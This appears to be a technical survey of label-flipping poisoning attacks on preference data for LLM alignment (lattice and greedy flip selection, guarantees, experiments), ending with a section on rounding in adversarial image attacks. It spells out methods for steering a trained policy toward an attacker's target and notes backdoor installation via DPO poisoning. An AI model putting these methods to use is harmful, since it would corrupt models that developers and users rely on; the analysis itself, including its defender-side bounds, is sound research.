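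Attackers rarely hit the target effect exactly, so they need to know how far a residual can move the trained weights from the target weights θ†. For log-linear policies, the extra term in the loss makes the gradient change by at least m per unit of distance along the line from θ† to the minimum. If the residual leaves a gradient of length at most ε at θ†, the minimum is therefore at most ε/m away. For example, with m = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, training ends within 0.1 of θ†.

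Similar weights also mean similar policies. Yang and colleagues first used a lemma by Nika and colleagues, which bounds the L1 distance between the two policies, averaged over prompts, by 2√d times the distance between their weights, where d is the number of features. With 768 features and weights 0.1 apart, the bound is 5.5, which is useless because the L1 distance between two probability distributions is never more than 2.

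A result in the later paper by Yang and colleagues leads to a much better bound. The KL divergence between two log-linear policies is at most half the squared distance between their weights, or 0.005 in this example. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the L1 distance is at most the square root of twice the KL divergence. So the L1 distance between the policies is at most the distance between their weights, here 0.1, whatever the number of features.

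Both steps can fail for a neural network. The first step can fail because some points where the loss has zero gradient are not minima. For example, the loss (θ² − 1)² has zero gradient at θ = 0, so an attacker who aims for 0 has a residual of exactly zero. But 0 is a local maximum, so training that starts at 0.1 moves away from it and ends at 1. The second step can fail because no general rule limits how much a small change in the network's weights can change its answers.

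The columns are also harder to obtain. For a neural policy, vᵢ is o·β times the difference between the gradients of log π(a|s) and log π(b|s), so the attacker must compute gradients for every comparison. Yang and colleagues still used flips chosen this way to move a very small neural policy well away from its unpoisoned version, but they give no guarantee that such an attack reaches its target.

### Three mismatches with the closest vector problem

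The obvious lattice method is to let the coefficients be any integers, find a z that makes ‖Vz + g†‖ small, and turn z into a list of zeros and ones. Yang and colleagues give three reasons this can fail.

A CVP solution minimizes the residual, whereas the attacker wants the fewest flips that achieve the goal. Suppose three label flips raise a single total by 3, 2 and 1, and the attacker wants to raise it by 3. Flipping the first label does this, and so does flipping the other two. Both choices have a residual of zero, so they are equally good CVP solutions.

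Label-flipping attacks can waste many flips. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, show how to reduce the number of flips in the output of any such attack while keeping the intended effect. The reduction is largest when the reward model has few features compared with the size of the dataset. In that case V has many more columns than rows, and many different sets of flips can have nearly the same effect.

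**Unlimited coefficients.** The solution may require flipping one label twice and another −1 times.

An attacker can truncate the coefficients to the permitted range by replacing negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. This is the same as clipping, and it can leave a larger residual than no attack.

### The Binary-Aware Lattice Attack

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to build the preference for few flips and small coefficients into the lattice. Their Binary-Aware Lattice Attack works as follows:

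1. Choose a penalty weight M > 0 and stack M times the identity matrix under V. Column i then consists of vᵢ followed by n new coordinates, which are all 0 except for an M in position i. Extend the target −g† with n zeros.
2. Reduce this basis with LLL.
3. Use the nearest plane algorithm to find a lattice point near the extended target.
4. Write this point as an integer combination z of the original columns.
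5. Truncate each coefficient to 0 or 1.

The squared distance from a lattice point to the extended target is

‖Vz + g†‖² + M²·(z₁² + … + zₙ²).

The first term is the squared residual. The second term adds M² for each coefficient of 1 and 4M² for each coefficient of 2. In a genuine attack every coefficient is 0 or 1, so the second term equals M² times the number of flips. If two attacks have the same residual, the one with fewer flips is therefore closer to the target.

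The new coordinates also make the columns linearly independent. If a combination of the extended columns is zero, its last n coordinates Mz₁, …, Mzₙ are zero, so all the coefficients are zero. The integer combinations therefore form a lattice with a closest point to the target, even if V has more columns than rows. Without the penalty, V = [1, √2] with target 0.5 has no best solution. With M = 0.01, the best solution is z = (−1, 1), which has a residual of 0.086. Larger coefficients can reduce the residual, but the penalty on them outweighs the improvement.

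To see the whole procedure, take the flips with effects 3, 2 and 1 again, and let the target be 5. The best attack flips the first two labels. With M = 1, the extended columns are

(3; 1, 0, 0), (2; 0, 1, 0) and (1; 0, 0, 1),

and the extended target is (5; 0, 0, 0). LLL turns the columns into the shorter basis

(1; 0, 0, 1), (−1; −1, 1, 0) and (1; 0, 1, −1).

The nearest plane algorithm starts with the last vector and chooses the coefficients 2, −1 and 2, in that order. The resulting lattice point is

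2·(1; 0, 0, 1) − (−1; −1, 1, 0) + 2·(1; 0, 1, −1) = (5; 1, 1, 0).

The vector's first coordinate is the total effect, 5. The others show which labels to flip, here the first and second, and truncation leaves them unchanged. The coefficients 2 and −1 are relative to the reduced basis, so they don't violate the 0/1 limit. Basis reduction turns a box constraint into a skewed region, but it doesn't affect the penalty, because the penalty is part of the distance and distances don't depend on the basis.

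The attack is slow on large datasets because the extended basis has n vectors with d + n coordinates each, and the time needed to reduce it grows quickly with n. Yang and colleagues therefore use it only on small to moderate sets of labels.

### Two guarantees for M

The result depends on M. For the same three labels and the same target, the attack gives:

| M | Labels flipped | Total effect (target 5) |
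|---|---|---|
| 1 | First and second | 5 |
| 4 | First | 3 |
| 10 | None | 0 |

In all three cases the algorithm finds the closest lattice point, so the failures at M = 4 and M = 10 come from the penalty. No single value of M is right for every attack. If one flip hits the target exactly, its lattice point is at squared distance M², while the point for flipping nothing is at squared distance ‖g†‖². When M is larger than ‖g†‖, the point for flipping nothing is closer.

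Yang and colleagues prove one guarantee for large M and another for small M.

**Large M keeps the coefficients small.** Suppose some set of K* flips has a residual of at most R, and no column of V is longer than B. If M is at least

M₀ = (B√K* + √(B²K* + 6BR + 3B²)) / 3,

then every coefficient of the closest lattice point is −1, 0 or 1. The proof supposes that some coefficient is 2 or more and lowers it by one. This reduces the penalty by at least 3M². Changing one coefficient by one moves the effect by at most B, so the squared residual rises by at most 2B times the old residual, plus B². The old residual can't be large either, because the closest lattice point is at least as close as the K* flips, whose squared distance is at most R² + M²K*. Above M₀, the saving always exceeds the increase, so the original point was not the closest. The same argument works for coefficients of −2 or less.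 In the example with effects 3, 2 and 1, B = 3, K* = 2 and R = 0, which gives M₀ ≈ 3.65.

The closest lattice point can still have a coefficient of −1, because −1 adds M² to the squared distance, the same as 1. Suppose three flips have the effects 1, 1 and −1.1, and the target is 2. Flipping the first two labels reaches the target exactly, and M₀ is just under 1.34. With M = 1.34, the closest lattice point uses the third label −1 times, for an effect of 1.1. Its squared distance is about 2.6, compared with about 3.6 for flipping the first two labels. Truncation then changes the −1 to 0, so no labels are flipped.

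Yang and colleagues also prove that if all coefficients must be nonnegative, then above M₀ every coefficient of the best solution is 0 or 1. But neither LLL nor the nearest plane algorithm can enforce nonnegativity, which is half of the box constraint.

**Small M finds the fewest flips.** Suppose an exact attack exists and the smallest one has K* flips. For each smaller number k, let ρₖ be the lowest residual that k flips can achieve. Leaving out K* − k flips saves M²(K* − k) in penalties and adds ρₖ² to the squared residual. If

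ρₖ² > M²(K* − k) for every k from 0 to K* − 1,

then it never pays to leave flips out. Among all lists of zeros and ones, the one with the lowest total cost is then an exact attack with K* flips. This is the separation condition. In the example with effects 3, 2 and 1 and target 5, the best residual is 5 with no flips and 2 with one flip, so M must satisfy 25 > 2M² and 4 > M². The condition holds when M is below 2.

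An attacker can't easily use this condition to choose M, because computing the ρₖ requires searching through all smaller sets of flips. Yang and colleagues use the condition only to test the theory. An attacker can instead run the attack with many values of M, truncate each answer and keep the best.

The separation condition compares only lists of zeros and ones, while the lattice also contains points with other coefficients. Suppose five flips have the effects 9, 6, 1, 1 and 1, and the target is 3. The smallest exact attack flips the last three labels, which gives a squared distance of 3M². The separation condition holds for every M below 1. But the closest lattice point has coefficient 1 for the first flip and −1 for the second, because 9 − 6 = 3 also reaches the target exactly and its squared distance is only 2M². Truncation then keeps only the first flip, which overshoots the target by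 6. No value of M makes the right attack the closest lattice point, since 2M² is always smaller than 3M².

### Why the two conditions never hold together

An M that met both conditions would give stronger assurance. Yang and colleagues note that such an M need not exist, and a short calculation shows that it never does.

If we remove one flip from a smallest exact attack with K* ≥ 1 flips, the residual is that flip's effect, which has length at most B. Therefore ρₖ ≤ B for k = K* − 1. The separation condition requires ρₖ² > M² for this k, so M < B.

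Since the attack is exact, R = 0, and the formula for M₀ simplifies to

M₀ = B·(√K* + √(K* + 3)) / 3.

The threshold M₀ increases with K* and equals B·(1 + 2)/3 = B at K* = 1, so it is at least B. Separation, however, requires M to be less than B. The gap between M₀ and B widens as the attack grows, because M₀ is about ⅔·B√K* for large K*.

The values Yang and colleagues computed for their experiments fit this. In a synthetic problem with B = 1 and K* = 5, separation holds up to M ≈ 0.68, and M₀ ≈ 1.69. In a problem built from real preference data, with B ≈ 3.47 and K* = 7, the two thresholds are 1.32 and 6.72.

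The attack can still succeed when the two conditions conflict, because both are sufficient but not necessary. With effects 3, 2 and 1, it succeeded at M = 1, far below M₀ ≈ 3.65, and the closest lattice point is the right attack for every M between 0 and 2. Yang and colleagues' experiments also recover the right flips almost perfectly at small M. But no choice of M has been proven to make the closest lattice point a valid attack with the fewest flips.

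Even such a proof would not be enough, because it would apply only to the closest lattice point, and LLL with the nearest plane algorithm may return a different one. This method's worst-case approximation factor grows exponentially with the number of labels.

### Moving the target

Cryptographers met the problem with −1 decades earlier, when they were using lattices to solve subset-sum problems. In *Improved Low-Density Subset Sum Algorithms*, Coster, Joux and colleagues trace the weakness of an older method to the many short lattice vectors with some coefficients equal to −1. Their remedy amounts to moving the target so that its extra coordinates lie halfway between the values for 0 and 1. The hardness proof for CVP does the same by putting 2s in the basis and 1s in the target.

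The density of a subset-sum problem with n numbers is n divided by the number of bits in the largest number. At low density, the numbers are so large that few subsets share the same sum. Given a perfect method for finding shortest lattice vectors, the older lattice solves almost all problems with density below 0.646. Changing a single basis vector raises this limit to 0.941.

In the attack on preference labels, the corresponding change is to extend the target with n copies of Mc instead of n zeros, where c lies between 0 and ½. The squared distance becomes

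‖Vz + g†‖² + M²·((z₁ − c)² + … + (zₙ − c)²).

Compared with a coefficient of 0, other coefficients then have these costs:

| Coefficient | Cost in general | c = 0 | c = ¼ | c = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | M²(1 + 2c) | M² | 1.5M² | 2M² |
| 1 | M²(1 − 2c) | M² | 0.5M² | 0 |
| 2 | M²(4 − 4c) | 4M² | 3M² | 2M² |

The price of a flip is now λ = M²(1 − 2c), which the attacker can set separately from M. Up to a constant, the squared distance is

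‖Vz + g†‖² + λ·(z₁ + … + zₙ) + M²·(z₁(z₁ − 1) + … + zₙ(zₙ − 1)).

The last term is zero for a valid attack, because z(z − 1) is 0 when z is 0 or 1. For every other integer z, z(z − 1) is at least 2. The parameter λ sets the penalty per flip, and M sets the weight of the penalty on invalid coefficients.

For the closest lattice point, this removes the conflict between the two guarantees. A solution with an invalid coefficient has an objective value of at least 2M² − λ, while an exact attack with K* flips has an objective value of λK*. So if 2M² is greater than λ(K* + 1), the closest lattice point must be a genuine attack. If λ is also small enough to satisfy the separation condition with λ in place of M², that point is an exact attack with the fewest flips. The attacker can meet both conditions by making λ small and M large.

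In the earlier example, the effects are 9, 6, 1, 1 and 1, and the target is 3. With M = 2 and c = 0.4375, λ = 0.5. The correct attack, which uses three flips, now has an objective value of 1.5. The false solution 9 − 6 has a value of 8 because its coefficient of −1 is invalid.

Finding the closest lattice point is still the hard part, and a large M makes the nearest plane algorithm worse at it. The entries of size M outweigh the effects, so the extended columns are almost perpendicular and LLL leaves the basis unchanged. The nearest plane algorithm computes a real coefficient for each label and rounds it. As M grows, these coefficients all approach c. If c stays fixed below ½, they eventually all round to 0, and the algorithm flips no labels.

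The attacker can avoid this by moving c closer to ½ as M grows, which keeps the penalty per flip constant. The coefficients then lie so close to ½ that tiny differences can change how they round. For the effects 3, 2 and 1 with target 5, let M = 10 and c = 0.495, so that the penalty per flip is 1. The closest lattice point is still the right attack, which flips the first two labels. But the algorithm computes 0.513 for the third label, 0.522 for the second and 0.509 for the first. It rounds them all up and so flips all three labels, for a total of 6. With M = 1 and c = 0, the algorithm found the right attack.

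The best value of c also depends on how many labels the attacker expects to flip. If an exact attack flips 7 of 50 labels, its squared distance from the target is 7M² for c = 0 and 12.5M² for c = ½. Moving the target halfway increases the distance added by a coefficient of −1, but it also moves the target further from the attack. Nguyen and Stern, in *Adapting Density Attacks to Low-Weight Knapsacks*, set c to the fraction of coefficients that equal 1, as Coster and colleagues had suggested for such cases. Here c is 0.14 and the squared distance is about 6M². Nguyen and Stern point out that this gain over c = 0 becomes negligible when the fraction is very small. A coefficient of −1 then adds only slightly more to the squared distance than a coefficient of 1, so the shift helps least when the attacker needs very few flips.

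## Tests of the lattice attack against greedy selection and least squares

There is no proof that the Binary-Aware Lattice Attack always finds the best set of flips, so the evidence for it is experimental. Yang and colleagues tested it alongside a much faster greedy attack. Both often found the right flips, but ordinary linear algebra could probably have solved every test problem.

### Greedy selection

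The greedy attack is called Binary Matching Pursuit. It flips one label at a time, up to a budget of K flips, and keeps track of a residual r, the part of the target effect that is still missing:

1. Set r equal to the target effect, −g†.
2. For every label that is still unflipped, compute the score |⟨vᵢ, r⟩| / ‖vᵢ‖, where vᵢ is the label's column in the effect matrix V. Flip the label with the highest score.
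3. Subtract that label's column from r.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until r is short enough or the budget runs out.

The score is highest for the column whose direction lies closest to the line through r. Suppose three flips have the effects (2, 1), (1, 3) and (−1, 1), and the target is (3, 4). Their scores are 4.47, 4.74 and 0.71, so the attack chooses (1, 3). This leaves r = (2, 1), which equals the effect of the first flip, so the attack finishes in two steps.

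The rule can go wrong because it ignores the length of a column. For example, a fourth flip with the effect (6, 8) would point in the same direction as the target and get the highest score, 5. But it is twice as long as the target, so subtracting it leaves r = (−3, −4). The rule also ignores the sign of the dot product, so in the next step it chooses (1, 3), which now points away from r, and the length of the residual grows from 5 to 8.06.

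*Binary Least Squares* (Wen, 2025) proposes choosing the column that leaves the shortest residual. In the example, this rule chooses (1, 3) and then (2, 1), and does not choose (6, 8). If all columns have the same length, the two rules differ only in how they treat the sign. In Wen's tests, the new rule improved the probability of finding the right set by more than 25% compared with binary matching pursuit and was only slightly slower.

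### Coherence and the recovery guarantee

Greedy selection works best when the columns point in very different directions. The coherence of V measures the worst case:

μ = the largest value of |⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩| / (‖vᵢ‖·‖vⱼ‖) over all pairs i ≠ j.

This is the absolute cosine of the angle between the two most nearly parallel columns. It is 0 if all the columns are perpendicular and 1 if two of them are parallel. For the effects (2, 1), (1, 3) and (−1, 1) it is 0.71, because the first two are 45 degrees apart.

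Let b and B be the lengths of the shortest and longest columns, and suppose that some set of K* flips hits the target exactly. Yang and colleagues prove that the greedy attack finds this set in K* steps if

μ < b / ((2K* − 1)·B).

At the start, r is the sum of the K* right columns. Each of them contributes at least b to its own score, and the other K* − 1 can reduce that score by at most μB each. A wrong column's score is at most K*·μB. The condition ensures that a right column has the highest score, and the same argument applies at every later step. If the K* flips only come within ε of the target, the guarantee also requires ε < (b − (2K* − 1)μB)/2.

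The guarantee covers very few flips, only three when the columns have equal length and a coherence of 0.197. It also gets weaker as datasets grow, because many columns cannot all point in very different directions. In a later paper, Yang and colleagues ran the greedy attack on 160,000 comparisons with 384 features. By the Welch bound, any 160,000 nonzero vectors in 384 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.051, so the guarantee could cover at most 10 of the attack's 48,000 flips. It actually covered none, because 35,256 of the comparisons had a column of zeros, which makes b = 0. These columns were probably zero because the encoder read only the first 256 tokens of each prompt and answer together, so a long prompt could cut off both answers.

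### Proving that no small attack exists

Yang and colleagues also give two conditions that rule out every attack with at most K flips, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. If the attacker needs a residual of at most ε, no such attack exists when

‖g†‖ − ε > √K·‖V‖ or (‖g†‖ − ε)² > B²·(K + μK(K − 1)).

Here ‖V‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which V can lengthen a vector. Both conditions compare the effect the attacker needs with the largest effect K flips could have. A vector with K ones and zeros elsewhere has length √K, which gives the first condition. The second comes from expanding the squared length of a sum of K columns. Each column contributes at most B², and each of the K(K − 1) ordered pairs contributes at most μB².

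If the columns have length 1 with μ = 0.197, the target gradient has length 6 and the tolerance is 0.1, the left side of the second condition is 5.9², or 34.8. For K = 11, the right side is 11 + 0.197 × 110, or 32.7, so no attack with 11 or fewer flips exists. For K = 12, the right side is 38.0, and the condition no longer holds. The attacker therefore needs at least 12 flips. The lower bound from the column lengths alone is six.

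The spectral condition is weaker in this example. A random 200 × 200 matrix with columns of length 1 has a spectral norm of about 2, so the condition rules out attacks with up to eight flips. But its right side grows only as √K, so it becomes the stronger of the two conditions beyond about 16 flips.

One pair of nearly parallel columns anywhere in the dataset greatly weakens the coherence condition. With μ = 0.807, a value from one of the experiments below, the condition limits the combined effect of ten flips of length 1 to 9.1, barely below the obvious limit of 10. Both conditions also depend on g†, so a defender has to check them separately for each target model. When neither condition holds, an attack may or may not exist.

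### The experiments

In every test in the original paper, the experimenters choose K* labels at random and give the attack the sum of their columns as its target, so an exact attack always exists. They then count how many of the chosen labels the attack finds.

Some tests use random matrices with columns of length 1. The others use the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which comes from Reddit. A small language model, DistilBERT, supplies 768 features for each prompt and answer.

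| Attack | Data | Features × labels | Right flips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | Random | 64 × 20 | 5 | Almost all found for small M, rapid drop near M = 0.68 |
| Lattice | SHP | 768 × 50 | 7 | Almost all found for small M, rapid drop above M = 1.32 |
| Greedy | Random | 200 × 200 | 1 to 60 | All found up to 3, then a gradual decline |
| Greedy | SHP | 768 × 401 | 10 | More found at coherence 0.263 than at 0.807 |
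| Both | SHP | 768 × 50 | 7 | All found |

The experimenters tested the lattice attack with 25 values of the penalty weight M. They ran 200 trials on random matrices, with M between 0.05 and 3, and five on SHP, with M between 0.05 and 10. Recovery fell at about the value of M where the separation condition stops holding. The attack worked well far below the other threshold, M₀ (1.69 for random matrices and 6.72 for SHP), and badly above it, so in practice an attacker should choose a small M.

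The greedy attack did much better than its guarantee. On a fixed random matrix with coherence 0.197, it found every flip when there were three or fewer, as the theorem guarantees. With more flips it missed some, but its success declined slowly as the number of flips grew.

The experiments on SHP compared two subsets of 401 comparisons. One was random and had a coherence of 0.807. The other, with a coherence of 0.263, included a comparison only if its column was not too closely aligned with those already chosen. In each of 200 trials, the attack had to find 10 flips and could make up to 15. On the low-coherence subset, the residual often came close to zero after about 10 flips. On the random subset, the attack chose more wrong labels, and late mistakes sometimes made the residual grow.

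An attacker could not easily exploit this difference. The low-coherence test drew its target from the same subset, so the target was guaranteed to be reachable. A real attacker who considers only comparisons with very different columns may discard the ones the target requires.

Yang and colleagues gave both attacks the same 50 comparisons with seven right flips. The lattice attack used M = 0.9, and the greedy attack had a budget of exactly seven. Both found all seven flips and made no wrong ones. The lattice attack took 0.69 seconds, about 5,000 times as long as the greedy attack, which took 0.00014 seconds. Yang and colleagues caution that they designed the attacks for different problems, the lattice attack to find the fewest flips and the greedy attack to work within a budget.

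Yang and colleagues also retrained the policy to see how the flips affect it. In the matched case, the L1 distance between the clean policy and the attacked policy was 0.224. In the SHP tests, the distance between the policy trained on the attack's flips and the one trained on the correct flips was about 0.012. They conclude that the attack moves training away from the clean policy and towards the target.

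The distance of 0.012 is weak evidence for this, because it hardly changed when M was large and the lattice attack missed many of the right flips. Yang and colleagues explain that with so few comparisons, different sets of flips can produce similar policies. But a large M makes the attack flip few labels, which leaves the data almost clean, and in the matched case the clean policy was 0.224 away from the attacked one. These results are hard to reconcile unless the runs differed in some other way, such as the length of training. The count of correct flips is the more reliable measure.

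### What least squares would find

In every one of these tests, V has at least as many rows as columns, so there are never more labels than features. If the columns are also linearly independent, ordinary linear algebra finds any attack that hits the target exactly. The experimenters set t = Vx*, where x* marks the right flips, so least squares, which finds the real vector x that minimises ‖Vx − t‖, returns x*:

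x = (VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀt = (VᵀV)⁻¹VᵀVx* = x*.

For example, suppose two flips have the effects (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 1), and the target is (3, 4, 1). The third coordinate gives x₂ = 1, and the first then gives 2x₁ + 1 = 3, so x₁ = 1. This calculation does not assume that x₁ and x₂ are whole numbers, and it needs no penalty weight or budget.

Yang and colleagues did not test least squares, so this is deduced from the dimensions they report. It depends on the columns being linearly independent. Random columns are independent with probability 1. The SHP columns probably are too, because there are only 50 or 401 of them in 768 dimensions, but a repeated column or a column of zeros would make them dependent. A coherence below 1 rules out parallel columns in the tests with 401 labels, and computing the rank of V would show whether the columns are independent. If a column is zero, no method can tell whether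 the experimenters chose that label.

The greedy attack therefore failed on problems that linear algebra solves easily. On the 200 × 200 matrix, it missed some labels when there were many to find, while least squares would have found them all, barring rounding errors. The same probably holds for the random SHP subset.

The experiments confirm that a large penalty M suppresses flips in the lattice attack, but this isn't evidence for basis reduction either. Ridge regression, which adds the penalty M²‖x‖² to least squares and has no lattice step, shows a similar drop. If the columns are perpendicular and have length 1, it gives each right flip the coefficient 1/(1 + M²), which rounds to 1 only if M is below 1. The separation condition also holds exactly when M is below 1.

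Exhaustive search was also possible, since there are only 15,504 sets of five flips among 20 labels. The experimenters had to examine all 6,196 sets of at most four flips to compute the separation threshold for five.

### A harder test

The lattice step could matter if there are more labels than features. Many real vectors x then solve Vx = t, and least squares does not favor the one made of zeros and ones. For example, three flips might raise a single total by 3, 2 and 1, with a target of 4. The shortest real solution, (0.86, 0.57, 0.29), rounds to (1, 1, 0), which gives a total of 5. The lattice attack with M = 0.9 returns the correct answer, (1, 0, 1). The greedy attack's first choice is arbitrary, because in one dimension all columns are parallel and all scores are equal.

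The test would also be harder with targets that no set of flips reaches exactly. Almost every model an attacker might choose is such a target, because 50 labels allow only 2⁵⁰ sets of flips, each leading to one trained model, while a target's weights can vary continuously. Least squares then returns fractions, and rounding them can give a much worse set of flips than the best one if some columns are nearly parallel, as with the basis (5, 2), (7, 3). Nearest plane on a reduced basis is designed for such cases.

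An experiment could keep the 50 SHP comparisons and the seven flips but compress the 768 features to ten. The right set would normally still be the only exact solution, since sums of real-valued columns rarely coincide, but least squares could no longer identify it. There are about 100 million sets of seven flips, few enough to check them all, which would show how close each method comes to the best set. Adding noise to the target would test the other difficulty. If the lattice attack beat both greedy selection and rounded least squares under these conditions, that would be evidence that basis reduction is useful.

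The later paper by Yang and colleagues includes a test with both properties, but only for the greedy attack. The test uses 160,000 comparisons and 384 features, and the target model is as far from the reference model as the clean model is, but in the opposite direction. After 48,000 flips, the residual was 9.4% of the target effect. Training on the attacked data moved the weights 30.7 away from the clean model, while the target was 40.3 away, so the result was still at least 9.6 from the target. Even a fairly small residual can leave the weights a considerable distance from the target if the training loss has no extra term to hold them in place, as in this test.

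The lattice attack could not run on this problem because the basis given to LLL would have 160,000 vectors with 160,384 coordinates each, or about 26 billion entries.

In the same experiment, the divergence depended heavily on which labels were flipped. With 48,000 random flips, the KL divergence from the clean policy was 0.041, compared with 0.155 for flipping the longest columns and 0.289 for the greedy attack. A training method that corrects for random flips reduced the divergence to 0.010 when the flips were random, but raised the divergence under the greedy attack to 1.079. Data about careless annotators are therefore of little use for estimating the damage that a deliberate attacker could do.

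### Other ways to choose the labels

Most other attacks on preference data choose comparisons by a simple rule or a score. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attack that finds comparisons on a chosen topic and reverses some or all of their labels. RankPoison, from *RLHFPoison* (2023), is designed to make a model prefer longer answers. It keeps the comparisons whose reversal would favour the longer answer, discards those whose reversal would change a clean reward model's loss too much, and reverses the remaining ones with the greatest disparity between the two answers.

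Scores can also come from the training method. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024), the attacker ranks comparisons by a number that DPO computes for each one. Poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger in the prompt. An attack without a trigger needed about 25%. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), which targets models that take both images and text, the attacker crafts new comparisons and selects those whose gradients align best with the desired change in preferences. This resembles the first step of Binary Matching Pursuit, but the attacker ranks all the candidates at once and doesn't update the target after each choice.

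Updating the target after each selection prevents redundant choices. Suppose the target is (3, 4) and the available effects are (2, 1) and two copies of (1, 3). A one-time ranking by alignment selects both copies, for a total of (2, 6) and a residual of 2.24. The greedy attack selects one copy, recomputes the scores and then selects (2, 1), which matches the target exactly.

*Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports a similar problem in language models, although its attacker adds poisoned examples instead of flipping labels. Choosing examples by their estimated individual influence can give a poor set, and selecting too aggressively this way can even make the attack less successful. In three tests on Llama 3 8B, a method that learns to evaluate whole sets raised the backdoor success rate by an average of 30 percentage points over the best individual ranking. The result supports choosing changes jointly,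 but it doesn't show that a lattice is the right way to do so.

The closest alternative to the lattice attack is Kusaka and colleagues' method for reducing the number of flips in an existing attack. In the notation used here, it looks for the smallest change x that satisfies Vx = t. If the size of x is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, this problem is a linear program.

Their method is useful only when there are more comparisons than features. If the columns of V are independent, as they probably are in the lattice tests, no other set of flips has the same effect, so the method can't find a smaller one. The linear program also allows each label to change by a fraction, as if the attacker could alter the probability that an annotator prefers one answer. An attacker with a single label per comparison still has to turn these fractions into flips.

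## Dropping the integer constraint and rounding afterwards

Most attackers who face discrete choices solve a relaxed problem over the real numbers and round the answer at the end. For pixels, this rounding is Babai's rounding in an orthogonal basis, so it always finds the valid image nearest to the relaxed solution, though that image may no longer fool the model.

### Adversarial images that fail once saved

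Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, look for a change δ to an image x that minimises

‖δ‖² + c·f(x + δ),

where f is zero or negative exactly when the model gives the label the attacker wants. They write each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 (black) and 1 (white) for every real w, so gradient descent on w can never leave the permitted range. They also search for the smallest constant c that works. This keeps the change small, but it tends to leave the image only just across the boundary between two labels, where rounding can push it back.

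The repair, a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time, never failed in the experiments. Tiny whole-number changes can fool a model. In one extreme case, changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel made the image classifier Inception v3 mislabel photographs.

In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues ran 20 public tools with default settings and counted successes before and after converting the results to valid images. Fourteen tools lost some of their successes, and eight lost more than half. The table shows a selection.

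| Attack | Success before conversion | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner (L2), without repair | 100% | 10% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 23% |
| Decision-based attack | 100% | 28% |
| NES-PGD | 100% | 53% |
| L-BFGS | 100% | 77% |
| Fast gradient sign | 98.61% | 98.58% |
| Basic iterative method | 100% | 100% |

In a separate test on handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner's repair greatly improved the success rate without making the changes larger. But the repair needs the model's gradient many times, so an attacker who can only submit images and read the answers would find it hard to use.

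The basic iterative method loses no successes to rounding because it moves pixels by whole grey levels. Foolbox, a software package, adds a final search along the line between the original image and the adversarial one to find where the label changes. With that search switched on, the same attack lost 90% of its successes to rounding. This is good evidence that closeness to the boundary makes an attack more likely to fail when rounded.

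The problem also affects tools that defenders use to verify a model. One, MIPVerify, found adversarial examples for 42 of 100 digits, but none still worked when converted to a valid image. As with any relaxation, a real-valued counterexample may be a false alarm.

### Half a grey level

Rounding moves a pixel by at most half a grey level. The fast gradient sign attack in the table moved pixels by 76.5 levels, so rounding altered these shifts by less than 1%. Bu and colleagues removed this error by setting the step to exactly 76 levels.

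Rounding removes any change of less than half a level per value, however many pixels are changed. An Inception v3 input has 299 × 299 pixels and three colour channels, or 268,203 values. Raising every value by 0.49 levels makes a change with a Euclidean length of about 254, which rounding removes entirely. Rounding would preserve a change of the same length if it came from raising a single value by 254 levels.

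Suppose a linear classifier changes its label when its score rises by 40, and each of 10,000 pixels adds 0.01 to the score per grey level. The shortest real-valued attack raises every pixel by 0.4 and has length 40, but rounding to the nearest level reduces every change to zero. The shortest integer attack raises any 4,000 pixels by one level each and has length √4,000, or about 63, which is only 58% longer. Carlini and Wagner's repair would find it in 4,000 steps.

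Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Walking on the Edge*, analyse rounding for a change that points in a random direction. Measured in grey levels, a long change of length ρ across n values has an expected squared length after rounding of about

ρ² + n/12,

because rounding errors spread evenly between −½ and ½ have an average square of 1/12. For the 268,203 values above, the rounding errors alone have a length of about 150. A short change behaves differently. If ρ is below about 25, each value typically moves by less than 0.05 levels, and rounding almost certainly restores the original image.

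Their experiments included a standard attack based on projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes gradient steps and moves the result back into the permitted region after each one. When pixels could take real values, it fooled the model with a change of length 255 or less on 61% of photographs. With rounding, it found no successful changes that short. It still fooled the model on every photograph, but the changes had an average length of about 470. So an attacker can often make up for rounding by making larger changes, which are easier to notice.

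### Choosing which way to round

An attacker can also choose whether to round each pixel up or down. With two choices per pixel, a photograph has 2²⁶⁸²⁰³ possible roundings, and rounding to the nearest level produces only one of them.

Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, choose among them with a linear approximation. Let pᵢ be the real-valued change to pixel i, ℓᵢ the whole-number change that replaces it, and gᵢ the slope of the attacker's loss, which is negative when the attack succeeds. They minimise

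Σ [wᵢ(ℓᵢ) + λ·gᵢ·(ℓᵢ − pᵢ)],

where wᵢ(ℓᵢ) is the cost of changing pixel i by ℓᵢ levels, and λ sets how much the attacker cares about success. The sum has a separate term for each pixel, so a computer can minimise each one on its own. Since the linear approximation is crude, they test each result on the real model and adjust λ until they find the cheapest version that still works.

The two-input classifier from earlier changes its label if 3δ₁ + 5δ₂ ≥ 3. The shortest real-valued attack, (0.26, 0.44), rounds to (0, 0) and fails. In Bonnet and colleagues' method with penalty ℓᵢ², raising δ₁ or δ₂ to 1 adds a penalty of 1 and lowers the loss by 3 or 5, respectively. If the loss has a weight λ between 1/5 and 1/3, only raising δ₂ lowers the total, so the method returns (0, 1), one of the shortest integer attacks.

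*DMS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler rule, rounding each pixel in the direction the gradient indicates. In the example this gives (1, 1), which also works but is longer than necessary. In tests with fourteen attacks and ten models, this rule preserved the attacks better than rounding to the nearest level, always rounding down or always rounding up.

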